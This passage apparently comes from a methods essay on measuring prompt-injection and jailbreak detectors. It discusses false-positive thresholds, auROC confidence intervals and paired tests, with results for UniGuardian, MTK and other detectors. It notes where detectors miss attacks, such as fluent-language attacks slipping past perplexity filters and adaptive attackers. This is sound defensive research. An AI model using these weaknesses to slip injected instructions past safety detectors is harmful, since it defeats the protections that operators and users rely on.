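| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 8.5% |

The linear probe's 41.6% was the best result at a 1% budget of any of these detectors on any of the four models. MTK had the highest auROC but caught less than half as many attacks as the probe. Windowed perplexity caught almost as many as MTK, although its average auROC is not far above guessing. On Llama-2 it caught more than MTK (17.1% against 12.5%). At the 1% budget, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models because the suffixes look odd, but it missed most attacks written in fluent language.

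Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading their comparison as a ranking, since they had to adapt some detectors to these models. The averages also give a family with 19 prompts the same weight as one with 500. But their conclusion that none of the detectors provides broad protection at a 1% FPR doesn't depend on the ranking.

They also tried to improve MTK's poor detection of SAA by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts that resembled SAA. On Llama-3, its TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100% at the 5% budget, while its mean TPR for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A team making such a change needs to recheck every family, because detection of one can improve while detection of the others gets worse.

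### Setting a threshold

Lin and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that only a tolerable share of clean prompts score above it. If a company sets the threshold using only a small set of clean prompts, the FPR on new clean prompts may be quite different from the FPR on that set.

*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 clean prompts to set thresholds for its own detector and several others, with the FPR limited to 1%. On the remaining clean prompts, the FPR in the two main comparisons ranged from 0.3% to 3.7%, and it was above 1% for 11 of the 16 thresholds.

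This is about what we should expect. With 100 prompts and a limit of 1%, one prompt may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new clean prompt's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 gaps left by the 100 sorted scores, and two of these gaps are above the threshold. The expected FPR is therefore 2/101, or about 2%, and there is a 74% chance that the true FPR is above 1%. Setting the threshold just above the highest score would lower the expected FPR to about 1%.

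If ten of 1,000 clean prompts score above the threshold, the expected FPR is 1.1%, and there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 0.6% and 1.7%. Estimating an FPR of 0.1% with similar relative precision requires about 10,000 clean prompts.

Collecting more prompts won't help if they are unlike real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set some thresholds with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for an FPR of 5%. On real user prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly explain rates up to about 9%, but most of the five detectors' results were higher. On WildChat, another collection of real user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

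Thresholds that are too low also make detection look better than it is. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but its FPR on ToxicChat was 23.6%. When the researchers instead set the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was 5.4%, but it caught an average of only 57.0% of attacks.

One reason is that some of MTK's stored benign examples come from Dolly, so MTK scores other Dolly prompts as unusually safe. But the problem also affected windowed perplexity, which has no stored examples. Thresholds carried over better, but not perfectly, between the two collections of real user prompts.

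These results support Lin and colleagues' advice to set the threshold on prompts that resemble real traffic and check it on a second set of new prompts. Neither set should include the detector's training or reference examples. Researchers should report the FPR they measure as well as the target FPR. If possible, the second set should include some prompts from a later period or another group of users, because the traffic will change.

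Published comparisons often use the same data to choose thresholds and to report results. Jacob and colleagues did this, and write that they should have used separate data. Liu did too, and points out that it favours the detectors.

A sample of real traffic may contain unnoticed attacks. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, these have little effect on a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.1% rate, however, attacks could make up most of the prompts above the threshold. The threshold would then be too high, so the detector would raise fewer false alarms than allowed but miss attacks it could have caught. A team can prevent this by checking only the highest-scoring prompts, removing the attacks and recalculating the threshold.

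No threshold can fix another limitation, which is that tests on fixed attacks overstate the protection against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### When no threshold is good enough

Some clean prompts score so high that moving the threshold can't help. Shire and Kim studied this in *PIDS-Bench* by training three detectors: two neural networks, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simpler model based on word counts. They used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

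F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On an ordinary test set in which 53% of the prompts were attacks, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of clean prompts. Shire and Kim then tried 872 clean prompts from three public collections, chosen because they discussed security, system prompts, instructions or similar topics. DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of them. The word-count model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that could resist role-hijacking, even though a developer would ask for this to prevent an attack.

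The researchers looked for a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. They trained each neural network five times with different random seeds, and none of the runs had such a threshold. Among thresholds with a high enough F1, the lowest FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, averaged over the five runs, and 24.1% for the word-count model. The lowest FPR in any single run was 12.3%.

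The distribution of DeBERTa's scores helps explain this. Shire and Kim combined the 872 prompts with 600 they wrote to resemble attacks. In one run, 63% of these 1,472 clean prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. Few scored near an ordinary threshold, so adjusting it slightly would change little, and a threshold high enough to let the high-scoring clean prompts through would also miss many attacks.

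Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 doesn't help either. Over the five runs, the best threshold for DeBERTa ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but F1 hardly varied. F1 also depends on prevalence. Shire and Kim calculate that DeBERTa's precision would fall to 7.0% with one attack per thousand prompts, which would reduce its F1 to about 0.13. That calculation uses DeBERTa's low FPR on ordinary prompts, so precision and F1 would be even lower for a company whose users often discuss security.

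DeBERTa's overall FPR at a particular company would depend on how many of the company's clean prompts resemble the security-related ones, so the 31.4% alone doesn't predict it. If 2% did and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, the overall FPR would be about 1.8%. If half did, as might happen at a company that sells security tools, it would be about 16%.

The result also applies only to detectors trained on this data. At its default threshold, a ProtectAI detector flagged 8.3% of the 872 prompts, but its F1 on the ordinary test was only 0.904. Different training might meet both targets, but adding clean prompts that resemble attacks did not. Shire and Kim wrote 419 such prompts and added them to DeBERTa's training data. Its FPR then fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Testing only on their own prompts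 would have hidden this failure.

### The case for the areas

auROC and auPRC still have advantages. Researchers can calculate them without choosing a threshold or an acceptable FPR. This is useful early on, when a team is comparing ways to score prompts and doesn't yet know who will use the detector. Someone improving UniGuardian, for instance, might want to know whether 400 masked copies separate attacks from clean prompts better than 200. The answer shouldn't have to depend on one company's tolerance for false alarms.

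auROC and auPRC also use more of the data than a metric at a single threshold. With 500 clean prompts, the five highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% FPR, so a few unusual prompts can change the result a lot. auROC compares every attack with all 500 clean prompts, so it is usually a more stable measure of whether a new scoring method is better overall.

Shire and Kim use auROC to compare detectors whose thresholds were set in different ways. They tuned the thresholds of their own detectors on validation data but left the others at their defaults, so a difference in F1 might only reflect the choice of thresholds. auROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, though they warn that it also doesn't describe performance at any particular one.

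auROC can also help explain a low TPR. With thresholds set for a 5% FPR on Llama-3, MTK and the linear probe both missed nearly all the SAA prompts. MTK's auROC for them was 0.918, so its scores were already high and a somewhat lower threshold might catch many of them. The probe's was 0.586, so it could hardly tell SAA prompts from clean ones, and it would need better scores.

The areas are useful during development for these reasons, but a detector with a higher area doesn't always catch more attacks at a usable threshold. When Liu gave the detector Sheltron the user's request as extra input, its auROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. A team choosing by auROC would have picked the version that catches fewer than half as many injections at that FPR.

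## How large a difference between two scores has to be

UniGuardian's auROC on the Prompt Injections set is 0.7726 with the 3-billion-parameter victim model. That figure comes from only 116 prompts, 60 poisoned and 56 clean (counts derived in the section on auPRC). Another 116 prompts from the same source would have given a somewhat different auROC, and the standard error estimates how much it typically varies between such samples.

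### The standard error of auROC

For m poisoned prompts, n clean prompts and an auROC of A, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / mn}

Q1 is the chance that two random poisoned prompts both outscore one random clean prompt. Q2 is the chance that one random poisoned prompt outscores two random clean ones. Researchers who have the scores can count both directly. Anyone who has only the published auROC can use the approximations

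Q1 = A / (2 − A) and Q2 = 2A² / (1 + A)

These are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions, and Hanley and McNeil found that several other distributions gave similar standard errors.

For UniGuardian, Q1 is 0.629 and Q2 is 0.673. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.18, 1.92 and 4.21, which add up to 6.31. Dividing this sum by 60 × 56 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.043. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.085, on either side of the score, so it runs from 0.69 to 0.86.

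The next-best detector in that column is the language-model detector, with an auROC of 0.6917. The gap of 0.081 is slightly smaller than UniGuardian's margin of error. The language-model detector's published scores are consistent with it flagging 38 of the 60 attacks and 14 of the 56 clean prompts, which gives its auROC a standard error of 0.042. If researchers had tested the two detectors on separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.043² + 0.042²), or 0.061. The 95% interval for the gap would then run from −0.04 to 0.20, so the data would be compatible with the language-model detector being slightly better.

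Hanley and McNeil also calculated that a study needs 286 positives and 286 negatives for each detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true auROCs of 0.70 and 0.775, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Halving a standard error takes about four times as many prompts.

### Two detectors on the same prompts

Lin and colleagues gave both detectors the same prompts, so the calculation for separate sets may be too pessimistic. If the 60 attacks happen to be unusually easy, both auROCs go up and the gap may hardly change. With a correlation of r between the two auROCs, the standard error of the gap is

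√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.043 and the margin is ±0.084, still a little more than the gap. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the correlation is above about 0.54. We can't calculate the correlation from the published table, because that requires both detectors' scores for every prompt. It could well be below 0.54, since one detector masks words and the other asks a model to judge the prompt.

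DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced what is now the usual test for this situation. For each poisoned prompt, we find the share of clean prompts that it outscores, first with one detector's scores and then with the other's, and subtract. For each clean prompt, we do the same with the share of poisoned prompts that outscore it. If s_p² and s_c² are the variances of these two sets of differences, the standard error of the gap is approximately

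√(s_p²/m + s_c²/n)

When two detectors find the same prompts easy and the same prompts hard, the differences are small and so is the standard error.

A paired bootstrap estimates the standard error of the difference between two areas by resampling the test cases. The ROC software package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) draws a new sample from the original cases with replacement, keeping the numbers of positives and negatives fixed. It then recalculates both areas on that sample and records the difference. By default it repeats this 2,000 times, and the standard deviation of the differences is the estimated standard error. The bootstrap takes longer than DeLong's test, but it also works for the area under part of the curve and for TPR at a fixed FPR.

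The size of a difference is a poor guide to its statistical significance when the data are paired. Robin and colleagues smoothed one ROC curve, from 141 patients, in three ways and compared the area under each smoothed curve with the original area. A difference of 0.051 had a p-value of 0.0006, while a difference of 0.015 had a much smaller p-value, 0.0000006. A difference of 0.024 was not significant (p = 0.3).

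### Prompts that aren't independent

All these formulas assume that each prompt is a separate draw from the population of prompts. If a test set contains three rewordings of each attack, a detector that misses one will probably miss the others, so the three provide less information than three unrelated attacks. With k prompts in each group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the effective sample size is roughly

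number of prompts / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Sixty attacks that are really 20 attacks in three wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 30 independent ones.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used several paraphrases of each question, so it resampled questions and kept each question's paraphrases together. It cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones. The effective sample is then less than a ninth of its apparent size.

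Grouping also affects Liu's results on AgentDojo. The 585 clean outputs seem to be 195 outputs that each appear three times, so the five or six highest scores, which set the threshold for a 1% FPR, may come from only two distinct outputs. Liu's bootstrap resampled outputs within each class. This treats the copies as independent and probably makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

The film-review set is an extreme case of this problem, because all 910 poisoned prompts contain the same apology-letter instruction. The standard error of UniGuardian's auROC there is only 0.010, but this figure covers only the variation between reviews. Variation between attacks can't be estimated from a single attack, and resampling by instruction wouldn't help because it would draw the same instruction every time.

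### Intervals for auPRC

Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, recommend two simple intervals for auPRC. The binomial interval treats the area as if it were a proportion measured on the positives alone:

auPRC ± 1.96 × √(auPRC × (1 − auPRC) / m)

For auPRC, m is the number of poisoned prompts, because recall can take only m values above zero. UniGuardian's auPRC in the same column is 0.7843, so the margin is ±0.104. The harm classifier Granite Guardian comes second at 0.7302, and the gap of 0.054 is about half the margin.

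The binomial interval can extend past 1. For example, its upper limit is 1.05 for an auPRC of 0.95 with 20 attacks. The logit interval stays below 1 because its limits are calculated on the scale of log(auPRC / (1 − auPRC)) and then converted back. UniGuardian's logit interval is 0.66 to 0.87.

Boyd and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated data where they knew the true area. Both 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Bootstrap and cross-validation intervals did so less often when there were few positives, and some cross-validation intervals contained it less than 75% of the time. One reason is that bootstrapping and cross-validation estimate the area from fewer distinct examples, and estimates of auPRC from small samples are biased. In these simulations, 10% of the examples were positive, so the problem may be less severe on a balanced set. With only 20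 successful attacks, though, a bootstrap interval for auPRC may still be unreliable.

### The cost of dropping failed attacks

A success filter leaves fewer poisoned prompts, which widens the interval. The table shows the effect on the Prompt Injections set if the auROC stays at 0.7726.

| Poisoned prompts kept | Clean prompts | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 0.043 | ±0.085 |
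| 30 | 56 | 0.056 | ±0.110 |
| 24 | 56 | 0.062 | ±0.121 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.068 | ±0.134 |
| 15 | 56 | 0.076 | ±0.149 |

Removing clean prompts to restore the balance makes the estimate even less precise (fourth row). Adding clean prompts helps only a little, because with 24 successful attacks the margin would still be ±0.111 even if the number of clean prompts were unlimited. Researchers who expect 40% of attacks to succeed should therefore start with 2.5 times as many attacks as the number of successful ones they need.

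### How many clean prompts a low false-positive rate takes

With 56 clean prompts, one false alarm gives an FPR of 1.8%. The measured rate can't fall between 0% and 1.8%, so the set can't show whether a detector meets a 1% limit.

A detector that raises no false alarms on a small test set may still have a high FPR. If the true FPR is f, the chance of no alarms among n independent clean prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a detector that raises no alarms has a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on its true FPR. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no harm doesn't show that a treatment causes none.

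If a detector raises no alarms on 56 clean prompts, the upper limit on its false positive rate (FPR) is 5.4%. To show that the FPR is below 1%, a team needs about 300 clean prompts with no alarms, or about 470 with one alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 with no alarms.

Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best in Liu's agent tests, flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs. The upper limit on its false-positive rate is therefore about 0.9%, or higher if outputs from the same task tend to be flagged together. It flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's clean outputs, so the zero was a poor guide to its rate elsewhere.

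TPR at a fixed low FPR can be very uncertain too. Liu asked two language models to judge whether the same AgentDojo tool outputs contained injections. At a 1% FPR, a Qwen model caught 57.4% of the injections, with a 95% interval from 52.5% to 62.7%. A Llama model caught 55.3%, but its interval ran from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu attributes the wide interval to a few clean outputs that the Llama model scored highly, so small changes in the sample changed its threshold a lot.

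### Is UniGuardian consistently the best?

The section on auPRC showed exceptions to Lin and colleagues' statement that UniGuardian is consistently the best. Their table of prompt-injection results has five test sets and four victim models, so 20 columns for each measure. UniGuardian leads in 17 of the 20 for auROC and 15 for auPRC. These are the three columns where it trails on auROC, with the margin of error for each gap calculated as if the detectors had been tested on separate prompts.

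| Test set and victim model | UniGuardian | Leader | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 3B | 0.8049 | SmoothLLM, 0.8602 | 0.055 | ±0.026 |
| Open Question, 8B | 0.8448 | SmoothLLM, 0.8556 | 0.011 | ±0.042 |
| Jailbreak, 70B | 0.8294 | Language-model detector, 0.8444 | 0.015 | ±0.066 |

The margins for SmoothLLM are approximate because it gives many prompts the same score. Even so, its lead on film reviews is too large for the choice of reviews to explain, while the other two gaps could easily be due to chance.

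UniGuardian wins 17 columns, but its lead exceeds the unpaired margin in only eight of them, all on sets where the attack is the apology-letter instruction. None of its seven leads on Prompt Injections and Jailbreak, the two sets with varied attacks, exceeds the margin. A paired test might confirm some of these, but Lin and colleagues would have to run it or publish their scores for each prompt.

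UniGuardian usually scores best in these results. Its auROC averages 0.817 over the 20 columns, compared with 0.729 for the language-model detector and 0.705 for SmoothLLM. It also leads in every column of the main backdoor and adversarial tests, although one of those leads, in auPRC, is 0.7743 to 0.7739. Lin and colleagues note that in a separate test with rules injected into maths problems, a perplexity-based detector scored slightly higher with one victim model (0.9340 to 0.9338).

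### Many columns and a single run

Comparing two equally good detectors in 20 independent columns would produce, on average, one gap that is significant at the 5% level by chance. Robin and colleagues warn that their software doesn't correct for this. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which would reduce UniGuardian's eight clear leads to about five.

However, the 20 columns aren't independent. The four Prompt Injections columns use the same 116 prompts with different victim models. If those prompts happen to suit UniGuardian, they may suit it in all four columns, so four wins there are weaker evidence than wins on four separate sets of prompts.

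The highest score in a column also tends to overstate how good that detector is. Suppose ten detectors all had a true auROC of 0.77, each measured with a standard error of 0.043. If their errors were independent, the highest of the ten measured scores would average about 0.84. Testing them all on the same prompts would reduce this effect but probably not remove it.

Some detectors also add random variation to the scores. UniGuardian masks words at random and SmoothLLM edits prompts at random, so their scores on the same prompts would change with the random seed. Lin and colleagues report one value for each detector in each column, with no interval or repeat run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of questions. For a coding test with 164 questions, it gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for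 a paired comparison, and 1 to 2 points if researchers also average over repeated answers. Averaging helps because pairing alone can't cancel random variation that the two systems don't share.

Rerunning the detectors matters most on the large test sets. Suppose UniGuardian's auROC varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. This would raise the total standard error only from 0.043 to 0.048 on the 116-prompt set, but from 0.010 to 0.022 on the film reviews, and adding more reviews would barely reduce it.

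For the backdoor tests, researchers would also need to retrain the victim models. On film reviews with the "cf" trigger, the RAP detector's auROC was 0.92 with the model trained through a small add-on and 0.62 with the fully retrained one. The training method may explain much of that difference, but with only one model of each kind, researchers can't separate its effect from that of the particular training run.
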